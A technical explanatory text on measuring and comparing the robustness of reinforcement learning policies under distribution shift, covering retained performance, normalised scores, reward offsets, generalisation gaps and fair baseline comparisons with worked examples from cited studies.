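Besides the SAS, Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect, the difference between the 50-episode averages just before and just after the change. The later average leaves out episode 201 and takes in episode 251. If $x_t$ is 1 for a success in episode $t$ and 0 for a failure, the immediate effect is

$$\frac{x_{251} - x_{201}}{50}$$

In a single run, the drop can only be −0.02, 0 or 0.02. A drop of 0.02 requires a failure in episode 251 and a success in episode 201. The average over five runs must be a multiple of 0.004, and all fifteen reported values are. DQN had the largest drop, 0.020, after the change of starting position, so all five of its runs must have failed their first episode after the change.

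The other DQN results can be interpreted in the same way, because the episodes before the change were the same in every test. All five runs must have succeeded in episode 201. The drop of 0.016 for the shifted field of view therefore means that four of the five runs failed their first episode after the change, and the drop of 0.008 for moving obstacles means that two did. None failed with the changed reward or the rounded outputs. All five failed from the new starting position, although the reported drop of 0.020 could be mistaken for almost no immediate harm. However, five episodes are far too few to estimate a success rate.

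The averaging affects the other measurements too. An agent that succeeded in every episode before the change and in none afterwards would still have a $Z_{\text{post}}$ of 0.16, because earlier successes remain in the average for the next 49 episodes. The averaging also makes recovery appear slower than it is. If an agent fails 20 times after the change and then always succeeds, the 50-episode average does not reach 0.9 until episode 65 after the change.

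## Calculating and reading retained performance

When a policy is tested with noisy sensors or a heavier torso, the percentage of its score that it keeps depends on how the agent behaves, but also on where the reward designer set zero and how good the policy was before the change.

### Four ways to express a drop

Let $x_{\text{clean}}$ be the score without the change and $x_{\text{shift}}$ the score with it. Retained performance and percentage loss are

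$$\text{retained} = \frac{x_{\text{shift}}}{x_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{shift}}}{x_{\text{clean}}}$$

They always add up to 100%. The generalisation gap is a difference instead of a ratio:

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

$J_{\text{train}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ are the expected returns on the training and test contexts. If the test uses new levels, the gap is the clean score minus the shifted score. For noise or changed friction, the same subtraction gives the drop in points.

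The normalised score places any score $x$ on a scale between a floor, which stands for no skill, and a ceiling, which stands for the best attainable performance:

$$z(x) = \frac{x - x_{\text{floor}}}{x_{\text{ceiling}} - x_{\text{floor}}}$$

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 80% of episodes, and in 60% after someone moves the camera. The arm retains 75% of its clean score and loses 25%, which readers can easily confuse with the gap of 20 percentage points. If a random policy succeeds in 10% of episodes and the best known policy in 90%, the arm's normalised score falls from 0.875 to 0.625.

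| Measure | What it gives | When it is undefined or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Retained performance | The share of the policy's own clean score that is left | Undefined if the clean score is 0; misleading if a score is negative, if the clean score is near the floor, or if a score of 0 does not mean "no skill" |
| Percentage loss | The share that is gone | In the same cases |
| Generalisation gap | The drop in points | Always defined, but not comparable between tasks with different rewards; about 0 for a policy that fails everywhere |
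| Normalised score | The position between no skill and the best attainable performance | Undefined if floor and ceiling are equal; misleading if either is badly chosen |

### Where the reward puts zero

Suppose a policy's return falls from 200 to 100 when the test conditions change, in episodes that always last 1,000 steps. It retains 50% of its performance. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, the policy acts exactly as before, but its returns become 1,200 and 1,100, so it retains 92%. Subtracting 0.15 from the reward for every step instead would give returns of 50 and −50, so it would retain −100%.

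| Added to each step's reward | Clean return | Shifted return | Drop | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 100 | 92% |
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| −0.15 | 50 | −50 | 100 | −100% |
| −0.2 | 0 | −100 | 100 | Undefined |
| −1 | −800 | −900 | 100 | 112.5% |

In the last row, the policy seems to have improved, although it lost the same 100 points as in every other row. When both returns are negative, a worse return gives a higher percentage. Wibowo and colleagues therefore calculate percentage losses only from positive reference scores.

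Designers add such constants for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as rewarding an agent for staying upright or penalizing it for taking too long. The half-cheetah policy discussed earlier kept 15.7% of its return under observation noise. With Walker2d's bonus of 1 per step, the same runs would have returned 6,751 without noise and 1,901 with it, and the policy would have kept 28%.

The argument holds only if episodes have a fixed length. If a fall ends the episode, a robot that falls after 200 steps collects only 200 of the 1,000 bonus points, so the bonus rewards staying up and may change what the agent learns.

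Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the gap ten times larger but doesn't change the ratio.

### What a floor and a ceiling change

Adding a constant to every return does not change the normalised score, because the floor and ceiling rise by the same amount and the constant cancels in both subtractions. Multiplying every return by a positive factor does not change the score either, because the factor cancels in the division. With a floor of 20 and a ceiling of 300, the returns of 200 and 100 give normalised scores of 0.64 and 0.29. If the designer adds 1 per step over 1,000 steps, the returns become 1,200 and 1,100, the floor 1,020 and the ceiling 1,300, and the normalised scores do not change.

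Dividing the two normalised scores gives the share of skill that the policy retained:

$$\frac{z(x_{\text{shift}})}{z(x_{\text{clean}})} = \frac{x_{\text{shift}} - x_{\text{floor}}}{x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{floor}}}$$

In the example, this is 80/180, or 44%. The ceiling cancels out, so only the floor affects the share retained. The ceiling is still needed to judge how good the policy was originally.

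The result therefore depends on which return counts as no skill. Wibowo and colleagues normalise with fixed bounds that cover the range of performance and stay the same for every method and every change. In their example, a return of −100 on a scale from −1,000 to 0 becomes 0.90. If a random policy earns −200 on that task and the tester uses this as the floor, the same return becomes 0.50. Both calculations are correct, but −1,000 may be so low that an agent could only reach it by deliberately performing badly.

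The same problem arises in Walker2d. Suppose a walking policy's return falls from 3,994 to 2,000. It keeps 50% of its performance measured from zero, but 33% measured from the 1,000 points that a robot earns by standing still. Standing still is the better floor if the user needs a robot that walks, while a random policy is better if staying upright is already an achievement.

Retained performance can hide a complete failure if the random-play score isn't subtracted first. The Heist agents described earlier retained 43% of their training score on new levels, but they did no better there than random play, so they retained none of their advantage over it.

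A clean score close to the floor makes any such ratio unreliable. If a weaker Heist agent scored 3.4 on its training levels and 3.3 on new ones, it would retain half of its lead over random play. A measurement error of 0.1 in the second score would change that result to 0% or 100%. The tester should then report the raw scores instead of the percentage.

A success rate has a natural ceiling of 100%, though some tasks may be impossible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual scale for Atari games, where a random agent scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Agents can score well above 1 on this scale because the human score is a reference point, not a ceiling.

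Changing the environment can also change the reference scores used as the floor and ceiling. Random play may earn less on ice, and noise can lower the best score any policy could reach. Reference scores from the unchanged environment show how much performance the user loses. Remeasuring them under the change shows how well the policy did relative to what was still possible.

### A recycling robot with a steep curve

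Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, tested methods for transferring a policy to an environment that supplied no training data. In one problem, a robot with two battery levels collects empty cans. At each step it can search for a can or wait for someone to bring one. A successful search earns a high reward, while a failed one drains the battery and brings a large penalty. Waiting earns a small reward and doesn't change the battery level.

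A search succeeded with a probability between 0.85 and 0.9 in the seven training environments, but 0.1 in the target environment. The proposed method uses all seven training environments to make a deliberately low estimate of how each policy would do in the target. It then picks the policy with the highest estimate, which here was a policy that tended to wait.

The scores are worst-case values over an uncertainty set, which contains all transition probabilities within a given distance (the radius) of the target environment's. If the distance is total variation, a radius of 0.1 allows up to 10 percentage points of probability to move from one outcome to another.

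| Method | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Last score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 134.45 | 82.05 | 55.17 | 41% |
| Training against an adversary that alters actions | 61.06 | 55.39 | 49.58 | 81% |
| Distributionally robust learning | 53.86 | 52.41 | 50.70 | 94% |
| Domain randomisation | 53.49 | 50.70 | 47.58 | 89% |
| Policy trained on the target | 148.30 | 95.35 | 67.84 | 46% |

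The proposed method scores higher at all five radii than distributionally robust learning, which trains for the worst transition probabilities in a set. But it retains only 41% of its score from the mildest change to the strongest, while distributionally robust learning retains 94%. Choosing a method by the last column would mean giving up 81 points under the mildest change and 4 under the strongest.

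The curves are probably flat because the policies already perform poorly in the target environment. Zhang and colleagues report that the policies trained without protection, such as domain randomisation, searched at both battery levels. Nine out of ten searches fail in that environment, so less favourable probabilities could not lower the scores much further. Distributionally robust learning starts from almost the same score, which suggests that its policy had a similar weakness.

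Much of the steep fall comes from the problem getting harder, since even the policy trained on the target keeps only 46% of its performance. As a share of that policy's performance at the same radius, the proposed method falls from 91% under the mildest change to 81% under the strongest, while distributionally robust learning rises from 36% to 75%. Another policy might beat the one trained on the target at the larger radii, because that one was trained for the target itself and not for the worst case around it.

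The percentages in the last column also depend on the zero point of the reward scale. The scores discount later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so in a task that never ends, adding 5 to each step's reward would add 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 to every score. The percentages would then be 66% for the proposed method and 98% for distributionally robust learning. Strictly speaking, neither column of figures gives retained performance, because the comparison starts at a radius of 0.01 rather than at the unchanged target.

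Some users would still want the flatter curve. A sorting plant might have to fix its staff and storage in advance and pay for every departure from the planned number of cans. A robot that always brings in about the same number could be worth more to that plant than one that brings in more on average but varies widely. A user who only wants as many cans as possible has no reason to prefer the flatter curve, since even the guaranteed minimum is higher with the proposed method.

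Caution is also needed if the change could be stronger than any in the test. If both curves kept falling as fast as they did between radii of 0.07 and 0.1, they would cross at about 0.11. A user who expects changes that strong needs to test larger radii before choosing.

### The choice of reference score in CARLA

So far we have taken the clean score as given, but published percentages sometimes use another score in its place. Wibowo and colleagues calculated losses for driving tests that Yuan and colleagues ran in the simulator CARLA. The agents learned to drive on highways using camera images. The tests then changed the weather and light, or moved the agents to narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts. Each weather score is an average over two kinds of weather. The table shows five of the seven methods.

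| Method | Reference | Easy weather | Medium weather | Hard weather | New roads | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 92.43 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 | 86% |
| SVEA | 90.42 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 | 96% |
| PIE-G | 90.08 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 | 87% |
| DrQ | 38.37 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 | 58% |
| CURL | 87.24 | 34 | 4.7 | 1.1 | −2.5 | 103% |

CURL's loss of 103% means that its return fell below zero. That is worse than having no skill only if a driver with no skill would get a higher return.

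DrQ has by far the smallest worst-case loss, and Wibowo and colleagues conclude that it was the most consistent method across these changes. But its reference score is less than half of SRM's, and SRM scored far higher than DrQ in all three kinds of weather. In the hard weather, SRM scored 45 and DrQ scored 23, even though SRM lost a larger percentage of its reference score (51% against 40%).

The low reference is only part of the explanation, because DrQ also has the highest return on the new roads. If its reference were 90 and its test scores were the same, its largest loss would be 82%, still the smallest in the table, but its lead over SRM would be about 4 percentage points instead of 28.

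Yuan and colleagues suggest that DrQ's policy had collapsed, so that it chose from much the same distribution of actions whatever the camera showed. If so, DrQ's results are not good evidence of robustness, because a change in the picture cannot affect a policy that ignores the camera. But DrQ's return fell from 32 to 22 between easy and medium weather, so either the collapse was incomplete or something other than the picture, such as a wet road, made driving harder.

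When a test changes the images, the score of a policy that ignores them is a better floor than zero. Suppose such a policy scored 16 in CARLA. In hard weather, SRM would keep (45 − 16)/(92.43 − 16), or 38%, of its lead over that floor, and DrQ would keep 31%. Measured from zero, SRM keeps 49% and DrQ 60%, so changing the floor would reverse their ranking.

### Why SVEA scored 108%

In easy weather, SVEA returned 98 against a reference of 90.42, so it apparently retained 108%. The easy weather may have suited SVEA better than the training weather, or the difference may be due to chance, since there were only five random seeds. The reference may also be too low, because it was measured differently from the test score.

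As in the earlier tests with the robotic hand, Wibowo and colleagues read the references off published training curves. They averaged the last 10% of training, which is 100,000 of CARLA's 1 million frames. A reference of this kind can differ from a matched clean evaluation in several ways:

- It mixes several versions of the policy, like the running averages in some Procgen projects. If SVEA's return rose steadily from 83 to 98 over the last tenth of training, the average would be 90.5, and the final policy would have lost nothing in easy weather.
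- Training episodes may include random actions for exploration, which a test usually leaves out.
- The curve may rest on a different number of episodes, and smoothing or tracing adds errors of its own.

A matched clean evaluation avoids these problems. The tester runs the same frozen policy with the same program, rule for choosing actions and number of episodes, and changes only the condition under test.

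The best score reached during training is a poor reference too. Suppose a policy's clean score peaked at 72 during training and ended at 66, and the final version scores 50 under the change. It retains 76% of its own clean score, but only 69% of the earlier maximum. Agarwal and colleagues found that such choices can outweigh the differences between algorithms. The published results for the algorithm CURL on 26 Atari games involved a maximum. When they scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it came out far above CURL's published result, although CURL had seemed better.

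The reference must also differ from the test in only one respect. Yuan and colleagues describe the weather on the new roads in CARLA as hard rain at sunset in their main text, but as the same as in training in their appendix. If it was raining, the loss reflects both new roads and new weather, and the right reference would be the score on a highway in the same rain. The medium weather score is the closest to that. Relative to that score, SRM retains 21% on the new roads instead of 14%, and DrQ retains 73% instead of 42%.

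### Averaging over several tasks

With more than one task, a tester can average the percentages or divide the average scores. These are different quantities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_{\text{shift},i}}{x_{\text{clean},i}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i x_{\text{shift},i}}{\sum_i x_{\text{clean},i}}$$

The average of ratios gives every task the same weight. The ratio of averages weights each task by its clean score, so a task with large returns affects the result most. In this invented example, the two calculations rank the policies in opposite orders.

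| | Walking | Grasping | Average of ratios | Ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4,000 to 3,600 (90%) | 100 to 20 (20%) | 55% | 88% |
| Policy B | 4,000 to 2,400 (60%) | 100 to 90 (90%) | 75% | 61% |

The ratio of averages makes sense if a point of reward is worth the same in both tasks, for instance if both rewards are in euros. Here the points are not comparable, and policy A scores 88% even though it has almost lost the ability to grasp.

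The average of ratios can also mislead, because one task with a low original return can dominate it. Suppose policy A's return on a third task rises from 2 to 10. The ratio for that task is 500%, which raises the policy's average ratio over the three tasks to 203%, while the ratio of averages barely changes.

The CARLA percentages cover one task, while those for the robotic hand and the robot arm cover three tasks each. Wibowo and colleagues averaged the scores across the three tasks before dividing, so these percentages are ratios of averages. The hand tasks are all scored by success rate, from 0% to 100%, so none can dominate the average because of its units. The arm tasks are scored by return, so a task with higher returns counts for more.

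Normalising each task's score before averaging removes the difference in units, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that a few tasks with extreme scores can still dominate the mean. The median avoids that, but an agent could score zero on nearly half of the tasks without affecting it. With a handful of tasks, a table that lists each task's score is safer than any average.

### The gap as a second measure

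Kirk and colleagues argue for reporting the generalisation gap alongside the test score. The test score would be enough if the benchmark resembled the task the agent will be used for, but in reinforcement learning it often does not, and results can vary greatly with the task and the hyperparameters. A user may then care how much performance changes when conditions change, as well as how high it was in training.

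A user might prefer algorithm B to algorithm A, even though A has the higher test score, because A's score drops much more from training to test. Suppose A falls from 90 in training to 70 in the test, and B falls from 60 to 55. If real conditions resemble the test, A is better by 15 points. If real conditions are as far from the test as the test was from training, and each algorithm loses the same number of points again, both score 50. If conditions shift further and the losses continue at the same rate, B is ahead. Preferring B therefore assumes a constant rate of loss, which a single test cannot confirm.

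Their objections to using the gap alone are stronger. A random policy has a gap of about 0, so in Heist it would rank above the trained agents by this measure. Their gap was 3.94, even though both did about equally badly on new levels. A method can also narrow the gap by lowering the training score without improving the test score. Kirk and colleagues see some use even in such a method, since it might be combined with another that raises training performance, if the two do not conflict.

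The size of the gap means little if the training and test contexts differ in difficulty or in how they give out reward. If the test levels are easier, a policy that generalises badly can have a zero or negative gap. The gap can still help to compare algorithms on the same contexts, so Kirk and colleagues recommend it for breaking ties between algorithms with similar test scores, and for users who need firm assurances about performance more than they need a high expected score.

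### The minimum report

Readers can calculate every measure in this section from the clean score, the shifted score, the floor, the ceiling and the severity of the change. Published results differ in how many of these five values they include, and a reader given only a percentage cannot recover any of them.

| | Heist, new levels | Recycling robot, proposed method | CARLA, DrQ on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
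| Clean score | 6.94 on the training levels | Not in the table, which starts at a radius of 0.01 | 38.37, traced from a training curve |
| Shifted score | 3.00 | 55.17 | 16 |
| Floor | About 3.2, from random play | None | None |
| Ceiling | 10, the reward for success | 67.84, from a policy trained on the target | None |
| Severity | New levels from the same generator, after training on 200 | A radius of 0.1 | Narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts, with the weather in doubt |

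A few dozen episodes with a policy that does not use the camera input would be enough to fill in the missing floor in the CARLA column.

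## Comparing a method with a baseline

A clean score, a shifted score, a floor, a ceiling and a severity describe how a change affects one policy's performance. Papers on robustness usually also claim that a new training method produces more robust policies than a *baseline*, the existing method they compare it with. A higher percentage supports that claim only if the researchers trained and tested both policies under the same conditions.

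### An example with randomised physics

Suppose researchers train two policies for a walking robot, one with a new method and one with a baseline, then test both with a heavier torso. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Policy | Physics in training | Clean score | Shifted score | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| New method | Randomised | 760 | 608 | 80% |
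| Baseline, retrained | Randomised | 740 | 592 | 80% |

The new method retains twice as much performance as the baseline in the first two rows because its policy was trained with heavy torsos and the baseline's was not. With the same training, the baseline also retains 80%, so the algorithm does not account for the difference.

The new method still scores 2.7% higher than the retrained baseline in both conditions. If that lead is larger than the variation between training runs, the method is slightly better in general, but not more robust. The difference between the first two shifted scores splits into two parts:

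$$608 - 320 = (592 - 320) + (608 - 592) = 272 + 16$$

Exposure contributes 272 of the 288 points, or 94%.

### The missing fourth policy

The three rows don't show how the new method would do without exposure. A complete comparison requires training each method with and without exposure, which gives four scores under shifted conditions.

| | Fixed physics in training | Randomised physics in training |
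|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 320 | 592 |
| New method | $x$ | 608 |

Suppose the new method's clean score is 790 when the policy is trained with fixed physics. If the policy retains 40% of that score, $x$ is 316 and the algorithm itself gives no protection. If it retains 70%, $x$ is 553 and the algorithm protects the policy against a change that was absent from training. The second result would matter more to users, who can't foresee every change, but the first three scores are the same in both cases.

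The benefit of exposure for the new method, minus its benefit for the baseline, is called the interaction:

$$(608 - x) - (592 - 320) = 336 - x$$

It is 20 if $x$ is 316 and −217 if $x$ is 553. A large negative value means that the algorithm and the exposure prevent many of the same failures. In that case, the 94% attributed to exposure depends on which change is counted first. If $x$ is 553 and the algorithm is counted first, it contributes 553 − 320 = 233 points and exposure only 55. Publishing all four scores is therefore better than publishing a single attribution.

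This design doubles the number of training runs. If researchers can do only one extra set of runs, the baseline with exposure is usually the best choice, because it tests the simplest alternative explanation. RRLS includes a similar comparison, in which domain randomisation alone achieved 52% of M2TD3's worst-case improvement over TD3. Packer and colleagues trained every method on both fixed and varied physics, which showed that plain algorithms often performed about as well as specialised ones.

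### What has to match

Exposure is one of nine conditions to check before comparing two retained-performance figures.

| What must match | Example of a mismatch | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Training contexts | One method trains on 500 levels, the other on 200 | Favours the method with more, or more varied, contexts |
| Exposure to the tested change | Only one method trains with noise | Favours the exposed method; if exposure also lowers its clean score, its percentage rises further |
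| Environment steps | One method trains for 50 million steps, the other for 25 million | Usually favours the longer-trained method in raw scores; retention can go either way, because a poorly trained policy has little to lose |
| Tuning effort | Researchers try 100 settings for one method and use the defaults for the other | Favours the tuned method, most of all if they tuned it on the test contexts |
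| Observation preprocessing | One policy receives four stacked frames, the other a single frame | Favours the policy with more frames under independent noise; differences in normalisation can favour either |
| Context information | One policy receives the floor's friction as an input | Favours the informed policy |
| Severity | One test uses a noise level of 0.10, the other 0.15 | Favours the policy in the milder test |
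| Test episodes | The two policies play different levels | Favours the policy with the easier levels; a different number of episodes affects precision, not the expected average |
| Rule for choosing the final policy | One method reports its best saved version, the other its last | Favours the method that reports its best; if only its clean score is a best score, its percentage falls |

A method and its baseline have to be tested at the same severity, measured in the same units, because noise of 0.1 can be large for one sensor and negligible for another.

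When a method also trains an adversary, there are two ways to count its environment steps. Suppose the policy and the adversary take turns and each trains for 5 million steps. A baseline trained for 5 million steps gets as much training as the policy, while one trained for 10 million uses as much simulation as the whole method. Researchers should say which they matched, or report results for both.

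#### Information about the target

A method can also receive context information without any extra input to its policy. In the recycling-robot experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave their method an upper bound on the distance between the training environments and the target. A search succeeded with probability between 0.85 and 0.9 in the training environments and 0.1 in the target, so the total variation distance was between 0.75 and 0.8, and they set the bound to 0.8.

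The non-robust baselines, including domain randomisation, did not use this bound, so some of the new method's lead may come from the bound's information about how different the target could be. For a closer comparison, domain randomisation could draw success probabilities from the whole range the bound allows, roughly 0.1 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues reply that experts can often supply such a bound. A user with no such knowledge can set it to 1, the largest possible total variation distance, and accept a more cautious policy. They acknowledge that domain randomisation may do better when the bound is inaccurate. Their results therefore support using the method when a good bound is available, but do not show that it is generally better than domain randomisation.

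#### Tuning and selection

A results table seldom shows how much tuning a method received. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) used a language model to write programs that define what an agent observes and what earns reward, a pair of definitions they call an interface. Their system, LIMEN, tries 30 interfaces per task and trains three agents with each.

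In one task, a four-legged robot called Go1 has to keep its balance and position under random sideways pushes. Each agent trains for 25 million steps, so the search can use up to 30 × 3 × 25 million = 2.25 billion steps before the final training run. A handwritten interface used for a single training run would have had far less tuning, so Jaswal and colleagues gave the same search budget to two baselines, one that changes only the observations and one that changes only the reward.

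The search also shows how selection can distort a comparison. LIMEN picks the interface with the highest success rate over three training runs. Jaswal and colleagues then trained ten new agents with that interface for the same number of steps.

| Task | Success in the three runs used for selection | Success in ten new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Go1, keeping its balance under pushes | 55% | 48% |
| Panda, a robot arm following a moving target | 67% | 45% |

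In ten new runs on Panda, the baseline that changed only the reward reached 70%, 25 points above LIMEN. Using LIMEN's selection score would have made the two look almost equal.

Using the same hyperparameters for every method favours the method they suit best, so it does not guarantee equal tuning. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues compared the robust methods RSC, ATLA and DBC on two robot-arm tasks. They list a full set of hyperparameters for RSC and only a few additional ones for ATLA and DBC, which suggests that these two otherwise used RSC's settings. Giving each method the same number of trials to find its own settings would be fairer.

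### One label, four protocols

A test called "robustness" or "distribution shift" may not involve a frozen policy. Gu and colleagues use two setups for observation noise, which they call "post-training" (noise only in testing) and "in-training" (noise in both training and testing). Other experiments with similar labels measure something different from either setup.

| Experiment | Conditions in training | Conditions in testing | What it measures |
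|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise, post-training | Clean | Noisy | How much a frozen policy loses |
| Observation noise, in-training | Noisy | Noisy | How well an algorithm learns and performs with noise |
| Reward noise on HalfCheetah | Noisy | Clean | How training noise affects the final clean score |
| Changed dynamics with LIMEN | Changed | Changed | How well agents learn the changed task with the same interface |

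#### Noise on the reward

Gu and colleagues trained PPO with Gaussian noise added to the reward, then tested the policies without noise. Their figure is labelled "Post-Training Attack on Reward", although its caption describes noise added during training. Wibowo and colleagues list the returns as 5,751 for the policy trained without noise, 6,812 with a noise level of 0.10 and 6,351 with 0.15.

The returns of 6,812 and 5,751 come from two differently trained policies, both tested in clean conditions. Their ratio, 118%, suggests that some reward noise may help PPO during training on this robot. It doesn't show that a policy improves under disturbance because, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't measure how much a fixed policy loses.

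Testing a frozen policy with reward noise would reveal little. The policy does not receive the reward as an input, so the noise can't change what the robot does. It would only slightly change the measured return. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps gives the total a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 3 points.

#### Retraining under changed dynamics

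For the experiment in their section "Robustness to Distribution Shift", Jaswal and colleagues kept the interfaces that LIMEN had found, changed the task and trained new agents from scratch. They did five training runs for each condition.

| Task | Change | Success on the original task | Success after retraining on the changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | Pushes twice as strong | 50.3% | 17.8% |
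| Go1 | More frequent pushes | 50.3% | 10.3% |
| Panda | Faster target | 53.9% | 45.1% |
| Panda | Target moves on a larger path | 53.9% | 29.9% |

Every agent trained under the same conditions it was tested in, so none of them faced an unfamiliar change. For a frozen-policy test, the researchers would have to run the agents trained with ordinary pushes under stronger pushes, without retraining them. Those agents might do much worse than 17.8%, or about as well.

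The experiment does answer another useful question, which is whether a team that retrains its robot for every new site also has to redesign the observations and reward. Jaswal and colleagues say clearly that they transfer the interface, not the policy, and conclude that the interfaces capture some structure of the task beyond its original settings. However, the drop on Go1 could mean that the interface is poorly suited to strong pushes or that strong pushes are hard to withstand with any interface. Retraining agents with a second interface under the same pushes would help separate these explanations.

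### Robust baselines built for another change

A baseline described as robust may protect against a different kind of change from the one being tested. ATLA, for example, trains a policy together with an adversary that falsifies the policy's observations, but Gu and colleagues tested it on changes to the environment. In one task, the distance to a door varied with the height of its handle, and in the other, an object's position varied with its colour. RSC, designed to withstand misleading correlations of this kind, earned more stable rewards than ATLA and DBC.

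All three methods trained with the changes present, so a difference in exposure does not explain the result. But the test matched RSC's purpose more closely than ATLA's. It shows that RSC is the better choice for these correlated changes, but not that RSC would also beat ATLA when sensor readings are false. A mismatch between the test and a method's purpose can also make a robust method look worse than an ordinary one. For example, NR-MDP trained against interference with its actions and scored below plain TD3 in RRLS.

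Researchers should report the uncertainty set of every robust baseline, meaning the range of changes it is trained to withstand. If the baseline can train against the tested changes, they should set it up to do so. If its design allows only one kind of disturbance, they can test both methods on that kind and on the kind the new method targets, and publish the results side by side. This comparison shows whether a method has only a specialised advantage, limited to the kind of change it was designed for.

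The size of the perturbations used in training matters as well as their kind. A baseline trained against an adversary limited to observation errors of 0.01 is poorly prepared for errors of 0.1, so a method trained with a larger limit may beat it by a wide margin only because the limits differ.

### Scores copied from earlier papers

Rerunning every baseline takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy the scores from an earlier paper. Their comparison then depends on that paper's choices for every item in the checklist, including some it may not have reported. The software may also have changed. Gu and colleagues list four versions of HalfCheetah, v2 to v5, so the name alone does not identify the version.

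Copying only one of a baseline's two scores from an earlier paper is worse than copying both, because the mismatch can make the baseline look more or less robust than it was. Suppose researchers rerun the clean test and get 800, and take the shifted score of 400 from a paper in which the clean score was 1,000. They would report 50% retained performance, whereas the earlier paper's scores give 40%. If the earlier clean score had been 600, they would still report 50%, but the true figure would be 67%.

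Running one well-known method under both the old and the new protocol takes little extra work and helps show whether scores copied from earlier papers are comparable. If the method's two scores agree, the protocols are probably similar enough for other copied scores to be useful. If they differ by 100 points, a new method's 50-point lead over a copied score is weak evidence that it is better. Even if the scores agree for one method, they may differ for others, since a change in preprocessing, for example, may affect only methods that work from images.

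### When exposure is part of the method

Some researchers would object to giving the baseline the same exposure to changes as the method. Domain randomisation and adversarial training work by exposing a policy to changes, so they can't be separated from that exposure. A user who knows that a robot will carry loads of up to 5 kilograms should train it with such loads, and has little reason to care whether the benefit comes from the data or the algorithm.

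This is a sound reason to compare complete training procedures. The claim must then specify the whole procedure and its range, such as "Training with torso masses from 1 to 2 times the default raised the shifted score from 320 to 608 within that range." It should also report any drop in the clean score. In the invented example, randomised physics lowered the baseline's clean score from 800 to 740, a 7.5% loss that applies even if the torso never gets heavier.

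A claim that the algorithm itself is better requires a baseline trained under the same varied conditions, because anyone with the simulator could have randomised its physics. If the new idea is a better way of choosing those conditions, the baseline should choose them at random from the same range. Some baselines cannot use varied conditions, for example because they learn from a fixed set of recordings. The new method's ability to use them is then a real advantage, but the claim should be that the method can benefit from varied training conditions, not that it copes better with unanticipated changes.

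Augmentation, which alters the training data to make it more varied, gives a policy partial exposure to the test conditions. A policy trained on images with random pictures pasted in has not practised with the exact video background used in a test, but it has learned to ignore moving or unfamiliar scenery. RSC also generates altered data while it learns. Researchers can apply the same augmentation to the baseline, which repeats the four-policy design, and add a test that resembles neither the training data nor the augmentation. If a method pastes pictures into the background, for example, the added test could move the camera.

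### Separate protocols in MSK-Bench

*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of controlling a simulated human body with 416 muscles. Its main comparison covers 22 tasks, from standing still to climbing stairs. Within each task, four algorithms share the same observations, rewards, rules for ending an episode and evaluation. Each policy also goes through the same series of tests, with noise added to its actions, noise added to its observations and random changes in muscle strength. The robustness score is the average success rate over each series, estimated from the area under the curve.

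| | DynSyn-SAC | DepRL | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 52.0% | 48.4% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Robustness score | 41.6 | 43.7 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| Tasks with any success | 16 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness score divided by success rate | 80% | 90% | 89% | 93% |

The last row is calculated from the two published rows at the top. PPO ranks first in it, although PPO succeeded on only one task. A percentage can therefore mislead when read alone, even under matched conditions, and Ou and colleagues sensibly publish the scores themselves. Readers who want to rank the algorithms by design also need the training steps and tuning effort for each, which may differ even when the rewards and observations are the same.

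A fifth controller, MuscleMimic, is a pretrained policy that imitates recorded human movement, so it needs reference motions that the other algorithms do not use. Ou and colleagues therefore compared it with DepRL on five tasks under a separate protocol, with the same success conditions and disturbances for both. They state that these results are not comparable with those in the main table and exclude them from its averages. MuscleMimic generally did better than DepRL on standing, jumping, walking and running, but it never succeeded on the stairs, even without a disturbance.

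Pooling the results would have averaged MuscleMimic over five tasks and DepRL over 22, under two different protocols. Reporting them separately gives readers a comparison they can interpret, though not a single ranking. The stair failure also can't count as a loss of robustness to changed muscle strength, because it already occurred without a disturbance.

Ou and colleagues took similar care when they tested language models that adjust the reward during training. In their first version, the reward's coefficients grew over time, which can change how an algorithm learns even if their proportions stay the same. To compare DeepSeek with GPT-6 Astra, they fixed the total size of the coefficients and used the same learner, network, training budget and evaluation. The body stayed up for an average of 360 steps with GPT-6 Astra and 247 with DeepSeek. With a fixed reward and no language model, it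 stayed up for 417, so comparing only the two models would have left out the best option by this measure.

### A policy trained in the changed environment

A baseline shows which of two methods does better, but both may be far below what is possible. A policy trained directly in the changed environment gives a reference for that. Let $C$ be the original policy's clean score, $S$ its shifted score and $R$ the score of the reference policy in the changed environment. The original policy's loss then has two parts:

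$$C - S = (C - R) + (R - S)$$

Part of the loss remains even after training for the change, and better preparation could recover the rest. Suppose the baseline algorithm in the heavier-torso example scores 640 when it trains with that torso from the start. Then 160 of the 480 lost points remain lost even with direct training, which recovers the other 320.

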